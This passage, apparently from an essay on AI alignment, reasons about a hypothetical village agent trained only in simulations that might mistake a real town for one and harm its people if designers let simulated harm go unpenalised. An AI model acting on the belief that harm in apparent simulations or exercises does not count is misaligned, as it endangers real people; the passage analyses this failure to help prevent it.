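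These models learned from human writing that an attack in an exercise hurts nobody, and then practised in settings where that was true. The village agent, unlike them, would have known only simulated places, so it would have even more reason to take the town for a simulation. But it would have lost a point whenever a simulated person got hurt, so believing the town was simulated would not excuse harming people there unless it had also learned that harm in simulations doesn't count. Its designers could teach it that by accident, for instance by letting it run over villagers without penalty while they tested its steering.
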